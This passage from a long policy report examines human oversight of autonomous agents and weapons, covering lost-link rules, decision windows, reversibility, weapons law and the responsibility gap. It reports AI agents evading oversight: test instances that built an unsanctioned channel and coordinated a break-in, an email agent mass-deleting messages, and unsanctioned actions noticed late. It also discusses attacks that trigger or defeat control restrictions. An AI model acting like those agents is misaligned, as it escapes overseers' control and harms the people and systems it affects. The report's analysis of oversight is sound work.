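If the longest silence allowed is 60 minutes, the score falls below 0.8 after 12 minutes, below 0.6 after 24, below 0.4 after 36 and below 0.2 after 48. A separate rule limits the agent to reversible actions as soon as it misses a scheduled check-in, or if the operator can't confirm that she understands its report. With check-ins every 15 minutes, a missed check-in would trigger this rule 9 minutes before the falling score would impose the same limit.

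Software outside the agent's planning enforces the restrictions. Below 0.4, it removes tools from the agent so that the agent can't reason its way around an instruction not to use them. Sahoo also wants the operator to send small test commands occasionally, such as moving a secondary sensor slightly. These have to look like ordinary commands, or an agent could obey the tests and ignore real corrections.

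Sahoo demonstrates the system only on his invented mission with eight surveillance drones. The score starts at 0.92 and drops to 0.64 when false sensor data misleads three of the drones. It falls to 0.58 when one of them only partly obeys a correction, and all eight may then take only reversible actions. The commander resets the mistaken drone's beliefs about the supposed target, and the score recovers to 0.86. Because the numbers are also invented, they illustrate how the rules fit together but don't show whether the rules would work.

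The scenario doesn't cover a lost link, because no drone misses a check-in. A drone that loses contact can time how long it has been out of contact and add up its irreversible actions, but it can't measure whether it still agrees with its operator. It also can't get approval for each action, which the fourth level requires. It therefore needs a much simpler version of the system that relies mainly on the clock and the remaining irreversibility budget.

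### When an opponent cuts the link on purpose

An enemy who knows that a drone flies home when it loses contact can end its mission by jamming the control link. A returning drone often relies on satellite navigation, so the enemy may also be able to lead it somewhere else by sending false navigation signals. GAO warned in 2012 that civilian drones, too, were open to deliberate interference because their radio frequencies had no special protection.

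An attacker can exploit an agent that stops when it loses contact, just as they can exploit one that returns. Someone who blocks a robotaxi's signal could strand it in front of a fire station. A thief may be able to disable a software agent that watches for break-ins just by blocking its check-ins. That agent should instead keep watching, give up any power to change other systems, and raise an alarm by a separate route, as good burglar alarms do when someone cuts the phone line.

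Designers can make the link harder to cut by adding a second link that uses different equipment, such as a satellite connection alongside a ground radio. They can make cutting it less rewarding by restricting the agent in stages, so that a short burst of jamming causes a short pause rather than a cancelled mission. A drone can check satellite navigation against its own motion sensors or camera images of the ground before relying on it to fly home. Encryption helps when the agent reconnects, since an attacker may pose as the operator.

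An opponent may also trigger restrictions without interfering with the link, which Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance". False data could lower a drone's control score, or fake evidence could make its operators distrust a good sensor and erase accurate information. An attacker could also make healthy drones look faulty so that the rest of the group isolates them. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret, varying them at random within approved limits, and testing against such attacks before deployment. Secret and shifting thresholds would also make the drones harder for their own operators to predict. They do little against plain jamming, because an attacker can know that losing contact will eventually trigger a response without knowing the thresholds.

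Armies that face jamming are also tempted to let weapons do more when they lose contact, but then even a broken antenna or a hill in the way would give a weapon more freedom to act. A safer rule is that losing contact never gives an agent authority it didn't already have. US policy applies a version of this rule to weapons that depend on a person to choose their targets. A drone that follows it can still finish an attack that someone approved before the link failed, so the rule protects people only if that approval was narrow and recent.

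## Can people be given more time to decide?

The owner of the bill-paying agent could ask her bank to hold every payment until the next morning. The agent would work as fast as before, but she would have the night to spot a forged invoice. Designers can give people more time in at least six ways.

| Method | Physical example | Software example |
|---|---|---|
| Warn earlier | A car detects a stopped lorry at 300 metres instead of 210 | An alarm sounds when an agent uses a password its task doesn't require |
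| Work more slowly | An underwater vehicle halves its speed near a wreck | An email agent deletes at most ten messages a minute |
| Delay the effect | A vault opens ten minutes after someone enters the code | A mail program holds each message for 30 seconds before sending it |
| Make a draft first | A factory makes one sample part for inspection before a production run | An agent puts its changes in an outbox until a person releases them |
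| Make the action reversible | A worker closes a valve instead of cutting the pipe | A deleted file stays in a recycle bin for 30 days |
| Group decisions in advance | A commander approves an hour of attacks on armoured vehicles in one area | A user approves a whole plan instead of each command |

At 30 metres per second, the extra 90 metres of warning gives the driver 3 more seconds. In software, an earlier warning can save days. *When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 instances of an OpenAI system under test found an unsanctioned way to exchange messages. They used it to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three days passed before OpenAI's security team realised that its own agents were responsible. An alarm on the unsanctioned messages might have sounded before the break-in.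 But early signs are usually weaker, so alarms that respond to them are more often false.

Slowing an agent down gives people more time to decide and limits the damage if they respond late. Summer Yue's agent deleted more than 200 emails before she reached her computer. If it had been limited to ten deletions a minute, deleting that many would have taken at least 20 minutes, and she would probably have lost far fewer.

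If the person does nothing, a delayed message goes out when the time expires, but a draft stays in the outbox. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Cordon that applies the draft idea to whole tasks. The agent works on a shadow copy, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox until the system has checked the result.

Grouping decisions mainly reduces the time people need to decide, because they do much of the thinking before the agent starts. The example of a commander approving an hour of attacks comes from *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by the retired American general Eric Wesley and the defence executive Aaron Poynton. Like any limit set in advance, the approval is only as good as the commander's forecast of what will happen in that hour.

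### When waiting pays

Delaying an action pays if:

*chance of error × chance that a person catches it in the window × loss > cost of waiting*

Suppose 0.1% of an agent's actions are serious errors, a person catches half of them during the delay, and each error that gets through costs $1 million. The delay then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500 per action. It is worthwhile if the reviewer's time and the cost of acting late total less than that.

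The answer is very different if the person catches few dangerous commands. The middle rows below use the rates at which paid testers refused such commands in Anthropic's study.

| Share of errors caught | Most the delay is worth per action |
|---|---|
| 50% | $500 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | $136 |
| 5% (testers who had already seen 50 or more requests) | $50 |
| 0% | $0 |

If errors cause an average loss of $1,000 per action and waiting costs $200, the delay is worthwhile only if people catch more than 20% of errors. Reviewers who performed like Anthropic's testers would catch too few to justify it. A longer window helps only if people use the extra time to catch more errors. If they catch 50% in an hour and 55% in a day, the other 23 hours are worth $50 per action.

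Delaying only the suspicious actions often makes sense. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are serious errors, and an automatic monitor flags 90% of the errors and 1% of everything else. It flags 1,089 actions, about 8% of which are errors. If each error costs $1 million and a person catches half the errors among the delayed actions, delaying a flagged action is worth up to about $41,000, but delaying an unflagged one is worth only about $50.

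Waiting can also become riskier over time. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* cites an industry tracker of how long attackers take to exploit a software flaw after its disclosure. The average fell to a year in about 2021, a month in 2025 and a day in 2026. Spending a day reviewing an AI-written repair once added little risk, but it can now give attackers enough time to break in.

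### Acting first and undoing later

If people can undo an action, it can take effect at once and they can check the result afterwards. *GoEX* (2024) proposed this for AI agents, combining an undo function with limits on the damage an agent could do. For example, if an email service can't recover deleted messages, the agent's software can copy a message before deleting the original.

Deleted data needs to stay recoverable for longer than people take to notice the loss. Railway's 48-hour recovery window would have been ample for PocketOS. But the UK's AI Security Institute took up to three days to notice its agents' unsanctioned actions, and a 48-hour window could have closed by then.

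Software companies also gain time by releasing an update in stages, starting with a small share of users. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update without doing this. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed, and many needed repair by hand. If the company had started with 1% of those computers and noticed the fault before continuing, about 85,000 would have crashed.

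Delaying payments has prevented some large losses. In February 2016 thieves used the Bangladesh central bank's credentials to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 payment instructions worth almost $1 billion. The New York bank held up 30 of them. A misspelt name led another bank to query a $20 million transfer to Sri Lanka, and Bangladesh got that money back. The other four payments, worth $81 million, reached the Philippines, where most of the money disappeared through casinos. The delays worked because somebody checked the payments and could still stop them.

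### What cannot be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an agent's action exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. Sending a document to an outsider fails the last condition even if the sender can delete the message, because the recipient may already have read it.

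They sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes. Of the 203 tools that change something, they put 115, or 57%, in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, only 75 stayed in the same class. Another 67 moved to a less reversible class and 6 to a more reversible one, so the drafts may overstate how reversible the tools are. Their software treats any tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible, which is a sensible default.

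Undoing an action can also destroy other people's work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and then someone else changed it. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the later change. Merging the versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a similar test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so comparing it with the original would not have revealed the loss.

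*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can reverse only some of the agent's effects on the outside world. If the software returns the agent to a point just before a payment but doesn't reverse the payment, the agent may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites research that produced double payments by exploiting faults in how agent software restores earlier states.

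When an action cannot be exactly reversed, people can sometimes compensate for it. *POLAR* (2026) describes systems that prepare a compensating step for each action and run those steps in reverse order if the task fails. If such a system had booked a flight and then a hotel, it might cancel the hotel and then the flight. The customer would still have to pay any cancellation fees.

Backups do not necessarily reduce the number of decisions people face. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs and estimated when the software would have asked for permission. Saving a copy before certain additions to private files removed one of the 1,904 requests in ordinary runs, and 14 requests in runs where an attacker had planted instructions. Most of the actions the agents attempted needed some other safeguard.

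### Five seconds before a strike

Nobody can undo a death, so people need time to intervene before the attack. In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation of a lethal attack and the attack itself. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), ARI asks Congress to write this minimum into law.

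Viteznik imagines a naval officer whose screen identifies an approaching boat as hostile with 94% confidence. The officer has time to read the score but not to ask what it is based on. She approves the strike, and the system records that a human made the decision.

The minimum would apply by default to attacks on people and on platforms such as ships or vehicles, but not to systems that intercept incoming rockets, grenades or mortar rounds, where even a short wait could be fatal. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but ARI wants them to notify Congress if they do. Armed forces could also require longer windows, for example where many civilians are present. Human approval would be the norm, and anyone who wanted to remove it would have to justify doing so.

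Viteznik bases the figure mainly on research into automated driving. According to her summary, people can't form even a basic picture of a situation in under three seconds, and more time helps little after about seven. She also cites a combat study in which ten-second delays made soldiers worse at telling friend from foe, and treats ten seconds as the point at which waiting becomes harmful.

### Does the evidence support five seconds?

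In the driving study, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), 34 people watched animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and indicated which were faster or slower than their own. Their accuracy in placing the cars levelled off with clips of 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of speed was still improving at 20 seconds.

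No clip lasted five seconds, and participants did not have to make any decisions. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly measured perception, which is only the first part of situation awareness. An officer also has to work out whether the boat is hostile, and the machine's information about it may be wrong.

Lu and colleagues also summarise experiments that are closer to the proposal. In one, few drivers given 2 seconds' notice of a hazard got past it safely, while those given 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better. In another, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as when they were driving themselves. Five seconds may therefore be enough for an obvious danger but too short for one that drivers have to work out.

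The ten-second figure refers to a lag in the information people were shown. In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) had 24 volunteers play a soldier with a map of friendly positions. The volunteers shot more of their own side when the map ran ten seconds late, even if they knew about the lag. Nobody made them wait before firing, so the study sets no upper limit on a decision window, but it suggests that the display must stay up to date while the operator decides.

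Viteznik also says that the Patriot operator who shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds, but the British inquiry put it at about one minute. If the inquiry is right, the case suggests that even a minute may not be enough time to decide.

### Would people use the time?

ARI itself argues that operators with ten seconds or less can't properly assess and override a recommendation, which would make five seconds too short. Viteznik replies that a minimum "can make a fix possible", though it wouldn't fix the problem. She and ARI accept that operators also need training and better displays, but argue that neither would help without enough time.

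Wesley and Poynton object that an approval can become a ritual, especially if the operator is under fire after 18 hours awake. The Cipher Brief adds that a reviewer who approves everything slows the system down without making it safer. In the formula for the value of waiting, too, a delay in which nobody catches an error has no value. In five seconds, the naval officer could look at an image of the boat, but she could not find out whether the system had ever trained on boats of that type. Those five seconds would be much more useful if she had already been following the boat for an hour.

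People can also stop attacks that should go ahead. Small Wars Journal reports a retired general's recollection that a soldier could qualify as a tank gunner by identifying 80% of vehicles on flash cards, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8%. At that rate, an algorithm would misidentify 12 of 1,000 targets. Suppose a person with 80% accuracy, whose mistakes were unrelated to the algorithm's, blocked every attack where they disagreed with it. They would stop about 10 of the 12 wrongful attacks, along with about 198 of the 988 valid ones. Losing roughly 20 valid attacks to prevent each wrongful one may be worthwhile in a city full of civilians, but not for a crew under attack.

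The result also depends on what happens when the five seconds run out. If the weapon fires unless someone objects, a distracted operator has the same effect as one who agrees. The Modern War Institute at West Point recommends that a system stop if it has no authorisation, and that agents act alone only when the stakes are low and the action is reversible, as when collecting more sensor data. Countdowns can also overlap. If a swarm produces 60 recommendations at once, one operator has five seconds for all of them, or a twelfth of a second each.

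### What if the opponent does not wait?

Five seconds matters little in some fights. A boat at 40 knots, for example, covers only about 100 metres in that time. But if two automated forces can each fire as soon as they detect the other, the side that waits may lose its weapons before it uses them. Viteznik concedes that the five-second minimum would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that attack at machine speed.

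She replies that American forces already work with delays, because data often reaches them late and some fast air-defence systems still give their supervisors a few seconds to intervene. The exemptions cover incoming weapons, and commanders could waive the minimum when speed was decisive. Her reply answers much of the objection, but the waiver weakens the rule. If commanders use it whenever they expect a fast opponent, the minimum will mostly protect people in slower fights. It could still prevent hasty approvals in those fights, and Congress would at least learn how often commanders waive it.

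Congress has not clearly taken up the idea of a minimum time for operators to decide. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require operators to have ways to intervene in an operation or end it, but mentions no minimum number of seconds.

The evidence supports giving people more than an instant to decide, but it doesn't show that five seconds is the right amount. Armed forces could test the figure by planting false targets in exercises and measuring how many their crews catch in 5, 10 and 30 seconds with the displays they would use in combat.

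## What do laws and standards require?

ARI's proposed five-second minimum would be unusual, because few rules set how long a person must have to decide. Most rules for vehicles and ships require that somebody be able to step in, and they also specify what the machine should do if nobody does. The rules for weapons are much less definite.

| Rule | Must a person be able to step in while the system runs? | What the rule accepts instead | Numbers it sets |
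|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 on weapons | Left open | Limits on time and area, with testing and approval before use | None |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | No binding rule yet | Still under discussion | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Nothing, but the measures need only be proportionate | Two people to confirm a biometric match |
| UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping | Yes, the driver | The car stops by itself | 10 seconds' warning |
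| California's rules on driverless cars | Yes, through a link to a remote operator | The car reaches a minimum-risk state by itself | 30 seconds to answer emergency services |
| International code for autonomous ships | Yes, the ship's master | A planned fallback state | None |

### The American directive on weapons

The US military's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires a weapon's design to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the armed forces use it.

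The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment over the use of a weapon means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it, and does not require manual control. A commander could therefore exercise her judgment before launch and have no way to intervene afterwards.

CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the Pentagon's policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The 2023 version still provides for weapons that choose and attack targets with no further human input. Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s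 AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target, and this determines how much approval they need.

| Category | Who selects the target | Does it need a senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator picks a target or a specific group of targets | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, but an operator can stop it | Yes, except for certain defensive uses |
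| Other autonomous | The weapon | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

A "specific group" might be one particular formation of tanks. All tanks of a certain model would not count as one, so a drone sent to find and attack any tank of that model would be autonomous.

In a senior review, three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces field it. They check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment.

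A weapon's category can depend on how the military uses it. Just Security cites the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to attack. An army could remove that step without redesigning the drone. However, the directive forbids American commanders to use a weapon in a way that would require a senior review unless the weapon has been approved for that use.

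### Attacks too fast for individual approval

The directive exempts an operator-supervised weapon from senior review if it defends a staffed base or a crewed vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and fires only at objects, such as missiles. These attacks arrive too fast, or in too great a number, for people to approve each shot. The weapon still has to go through testing and the ordinary approval process.

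The operator of such a weapon must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive doesn't say what level is unacceptable or how many seconds the operator needs. When a grenade will hit in half a second, she can't stop the system's first shot. She can supervise the system only by switching it off before it repeats a mistake.

The exception in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) covered only the defence of places and vehicles with people in them. The 2023 version extends it to the defence of drones and uncrewed vessels on operations, where waiting for a person might mean losing a machine with no crew aboard.

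Both versions exclude people as targets under this exception. The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that target people, but neither version does. Such a weapon would instead need a senior review.

### Limits on time and area

A weapon must complete its attack within a period and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it has to end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 text mentioned only the period, and the 2023 revision added the area.

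The directive sets no maximum area or duration. If a commander intends a weapon to search 500 square kilometres for six hours, the weapon complies with this clause by staying within those limits. The commander must still follow the laws of war, which may require much tighter limits.

### When the weapon loses contact

In 2012 the directive had an explicit rule on lost communications. If the link failed or degraded, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform could attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected.

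The 2023 text omits that sentence but keeps much of its effect. A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact can operate as an autonomous weapon, so it doesn't qualify for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons and would normally need a senior review. Officials could also have approved such a drone under the 2012 version, so the practical change may be small, but designers now have to work out the rule from the definitions.

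Under the clause on time and area, a weapon that has run out of time also needs further input to continue. Without a link it can't get that input, so it must end the attack.

### Waivers and gaps

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Under the 2012 text, a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits this limit, but another part of the directive still requires legal reviews of all such weapons. A law for the 2026 financial year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

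It is unclear how much the senior review has constrained anyone. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or designers had kept their weapons within the exemptions.

The directive doesn't apply to cyber weapons, so an AI agent that breaks into an enemy's computer network needs no approval under it. The directive also focuses on individual weapons, while much of the new software works earlier, finding targets and planning attacks. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this whole chain should itself count as a weapon system.

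### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since. It could have issued one without releasing it. The law requires it to tell the defence committees of Congress about any change within 30 days, but that notice may not be public. The 2023 text therefore remains the best guide to the policy.

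The memorandum gives some idea of what a revision would favour. It calls for the armed forces to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers. It also calls for their AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. The definition doesn't require the correction to come before the harm.

The memorandum also says that no company may be able to disable or substantially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects a mission from a supplier that objects to it, but it also prevents a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault from switching the system off on its own.

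In a letter to the Defense Secretary about the risks of a hurried revision, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment. Michael Horowitz, a former official whose job was to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

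Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says a January Pentagon memo on AI "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. But the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as current policy in late March, so the memo probably didn't repeal it.

Congress may put parts of the directive into law. A defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June would require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, enough monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of how a weapon selected its targets. It would also create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon office that tests these weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

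### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026 the convention's review conference extended expert work on a possible instrument to 2028 but did not agree to negotiate a new treaty. Just Security points out that the United Nations had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026.

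The talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. The main positions are far apart:

- The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and strictly limits the rest.
- Many states also want binding rules. The Cove mentions a joint statement by 42 of them in September 2025, which supported moving on to negotiations. About 30 countries have called for a complete ban.
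- The United States doesn't support a ban. It has argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. It prefers non-binding commitments, such as a 2023 declaration on military AI that 58 states have endorsed.
- Russia maintains that the existing laws of war are sufficient and opposes new binding rules.

In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5 for a resolution calling for progress towards negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it. The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without them, as other states did with landmines and cluster munitions, but it would not bind the countries that stayed out.

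Even a treaty might not settle how much a person has to do. The experts' working draft refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves open much the same question as the American directive does.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is more explicit about human intervention. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or control critical infrastructure. The Act doesn't apply to AI used only for military purposes.

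The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse that output, and to intervene or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". They should also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

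These requirements correspond closely to McDermid's conditions of knowledge and skill, and the phrase "in a safe state" addresses the damage that an abrupt stop can do. However, the requirements all apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". The article also doesn't specify how quickly a system must stop. A stop button that took a minute to work might satisfy the article for a system that ranks job applications, but not for one that controls a power grid.

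The Act goes further for one use, identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric features, and requires a human in the loop. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can exempt the police and border authorities. The second check helps most when the two checkers' mistakes are unrelated. If each misses 20% of false matches, both will then miss only 4%, but the second check adds little if both checkers trust the machine.

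The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply weren't ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as lifts.

Even then, Article 14 won't cover most of the software agents in this report, because an agent that tidies an inbox or writes code does not normally count as high-risk. It would not have required a working stop command for Summer Yue's email agent or a confirmation step at PocketOS.

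### Ten seconds on the motorway

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways while the driver does something else. It applies in countries that have adopted it, including EU members, Britain and Japan, but not in the United States. It sets precise limits, unlike the weapons rules.

The driver has to stay available. The car must check that she is in her seat with her belt on, and it treats her as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, have shown within the last 30 seconds that she is alert. When the system needs her to take over, the sequence is as follows:

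1. The car warns the driver and keeps driving.
2. If she doesn't respond, the warning has to become more intense within 4 seconds.
3. If she still hasn't taken over after 10 seconds, the car may begin to stop by itself. It turns on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second every second.

In a severe failure, the car may begin to stop at once. If a collision is imminent, it has to brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

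Ten seconds is longer than most drivers need to grab the wheel, and close to the time that one of the reviews of take-over quality gives as adequate. The rule calls for the driver to intervene directly, but it also requires the car to stop if they don't, for example because they have fallen asleep. Safety therefore doesn't depend on ten seconds being enough for every driver.

The regulation originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 167 metres during the 10 seconds after the warning and another 35 while braking, or roughly 200 metres in all. At 130 km/h, the total is about 525 metres, so the car has to manage without help for more than twice the distance. Its system must keep working throughout, even if a fault caused the warning.

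A car stopped in a motorway lane is also in a poor minimum-risk state. Stopping removes the danger of the car moving with nobody in control, but other drivers may hit it.

### Remote operators in California

A robotaxi has no driver to warn, so California requires a communication link that lets a remote operator monitor the car's location and condition and talk to its passengers. The car must also be able to reach a minimum-risk state without help. California does not require a person to approve each of the car's decisions.

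Under state rules that took effect in 2026, companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, including calls like those made to Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco power cut. Emergency officials can also send an electronic message marking an area as off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

The second power is probably more useful in a large emergency, because one message can move hundreds of cars. A company could meet the 30-second deadline by hiring more people to answer the phone and still have nobody free to move a particular car. The deadlines also apply only to requests from officials, not to the cars' own requests for help, which are the ones that piled up in San Francisco.

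### Ships without a crew

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous ships. The code is voluntary, but the agency plans a mandatory version that would take effect in 2032.

Under the code, every autonomous ship should have a human master. The master may be on shore but must have the means to intervene when necessary. The ship's designers must also define the conditions in which it can operate and a fallback state for when it can no longer stay within them. The fallback state could be stopping, anchoring or holding position, depending on where the ship is.

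The code sets goals and leaves the numbers to the design of each ship. This makes sense because the danger of a delay depends on where the ship is. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 460 metres in a minute. Losing the link for that long may not matter on the open ocean, but it could cause a collision in a harbour. The drawback is that each country's authorities have to decide whether a shipowner's plan is good enough, and they may reach different conclusions.

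### Is "appropriate" an empty standard?

The American government says its general wording is deliberate. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every context. The right level can differ across weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. For example, requiring someone to study every target for 30 seconds would make a defence against rockets useless, but 30 seconds could be far too short before an attack on a house.

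Technology also changes faster than policy. Horowitz told NOTUS that the current directive was written to be adaptable. Senator Mike Rounds said a new policy could be out of date within six months.

Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" is or who will decide it. The group also noticed that the 2023 revision replaced "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official explained that this followed the department's style guide and was not meant to change anything.

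The directive partly settles who decides. For weapons that need a senior review, it names the officials who must verify that operators can exercise appropriate judgment. Decisions about exempt weapons are left to ordinary procurement, where responsibility is harder to trace. The other half of the objection is stronger, because the directive gives the reviewing officials no test that a weapon could clearly fail.

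The Senate's draft bill would only partly fix this. It requires weapons to have certain features, such as a way to end an attack, but NOTUS points out that it doesn't define what would count as appropriate judgment. A weapon could have all the required features and still give its operator only half a second to use them.

Other governments use similar language. According to The Cove, Britain's policy refers to "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". General wording makes it easier for allies to agree, but it also lets countries with very different practices claim to comply.

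Regulation 157 shows that a precise rule is possible when the task is narrow. The cars it covers all drive on similar roads, each with one driver and one way to stop. Weapons vary too much for a single numerical requirement, but the Pentagon could set requirements for each weapon. Before approving a weapon, officials could record what the operator has to know, how much time she will have, and what share of planted false targets crews must catch in exercises. The weapon would fail the review if crews fell short.

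The directive already comes close to this. Before the armed forces field a weapon that needs a senior review, they have to demonstrate that its displays, procedures and training allow appropriate judgment. But the directive sets no pass mark, so Human Rights Watch is right that outsiders can't tell whether a weapon meets the standard. If the directive required one, its flexible wording would be a strength, because officials could set a different mark for a rocket-defence system than for a drone over a city. The Pentagon has to report to Congress every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and it could include the pass mark and the crews' results in those reports.

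## Who is responsible when nobody could have stepped in?

Suppose a commander approves a two-hour mission in which a drone searches a valley for enemy radar vehicles and attacks any it finds. An operator monitors the drone and can call it off. After ten minutes, jamming cuts the link. Eighty minutes later, the drone mistakes a civilian lorry for a radar vehicle and destroys it, killing the driver.

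The operator could not have prevented this, which suggests the following argument:

1. People are responsible for harm only if they could control what happened and foresee it.
2. When the drone attacked, the operator could do neither.
3. The operator is therefore not responsible.
4. The commander and the developers could not control or foresee the attack either, so perhaps nobody is responsible.

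Someone is "responsible" here if other people would be justified in blaming or punishing them, whether or not they do. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, distinguish this from causing harm. A scientist who drops a tube of poison because a fly gets in her eye causes her colleagues' deaths, but she is not to blame for them in the way she would be if she had dropped it on purpose.

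### The responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. He starts from the idea that responsibility normally follows control. If you burn down your house with an ordinary candle, you are responsible because you knew what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A manufacturer passes control of a machine, and with it responsibility, to the operator by explaining in a manual what the machine will do.

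Some accidents are nobody's fault. In one of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth is steering a rover through a sandstorm on Mars, with a 20-minute radio delay, when the rover falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody would blame the technician and that society would share the cost.

Matthias then imagines a rover that steers itself and learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, and it also falls into a hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the rover relied on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over what the machine does to be held responsible for it.

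By this reasoning, losing contact puts the drone's operator in the same position as the technician, but the loss of contact doesn't create a responsibility gap by itself. There is a gap only if the commander and the developers could not have predicted the mistake either. Unlike the imagined rover, most current agents don't learn while they run. But Matthias makes a similar point about neural networks in general, since their developers can test them but can't see directly what they have learned.

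Matthias also assumes that society can't do without such machines. That may be true of planetary rovers, but the Red Cross wants to ban weapons whose effects the user can't predict. If a commander can choose not to use an unpredictable weapon, she controls the decision to use it.

### Does responsibility require control at that moment?

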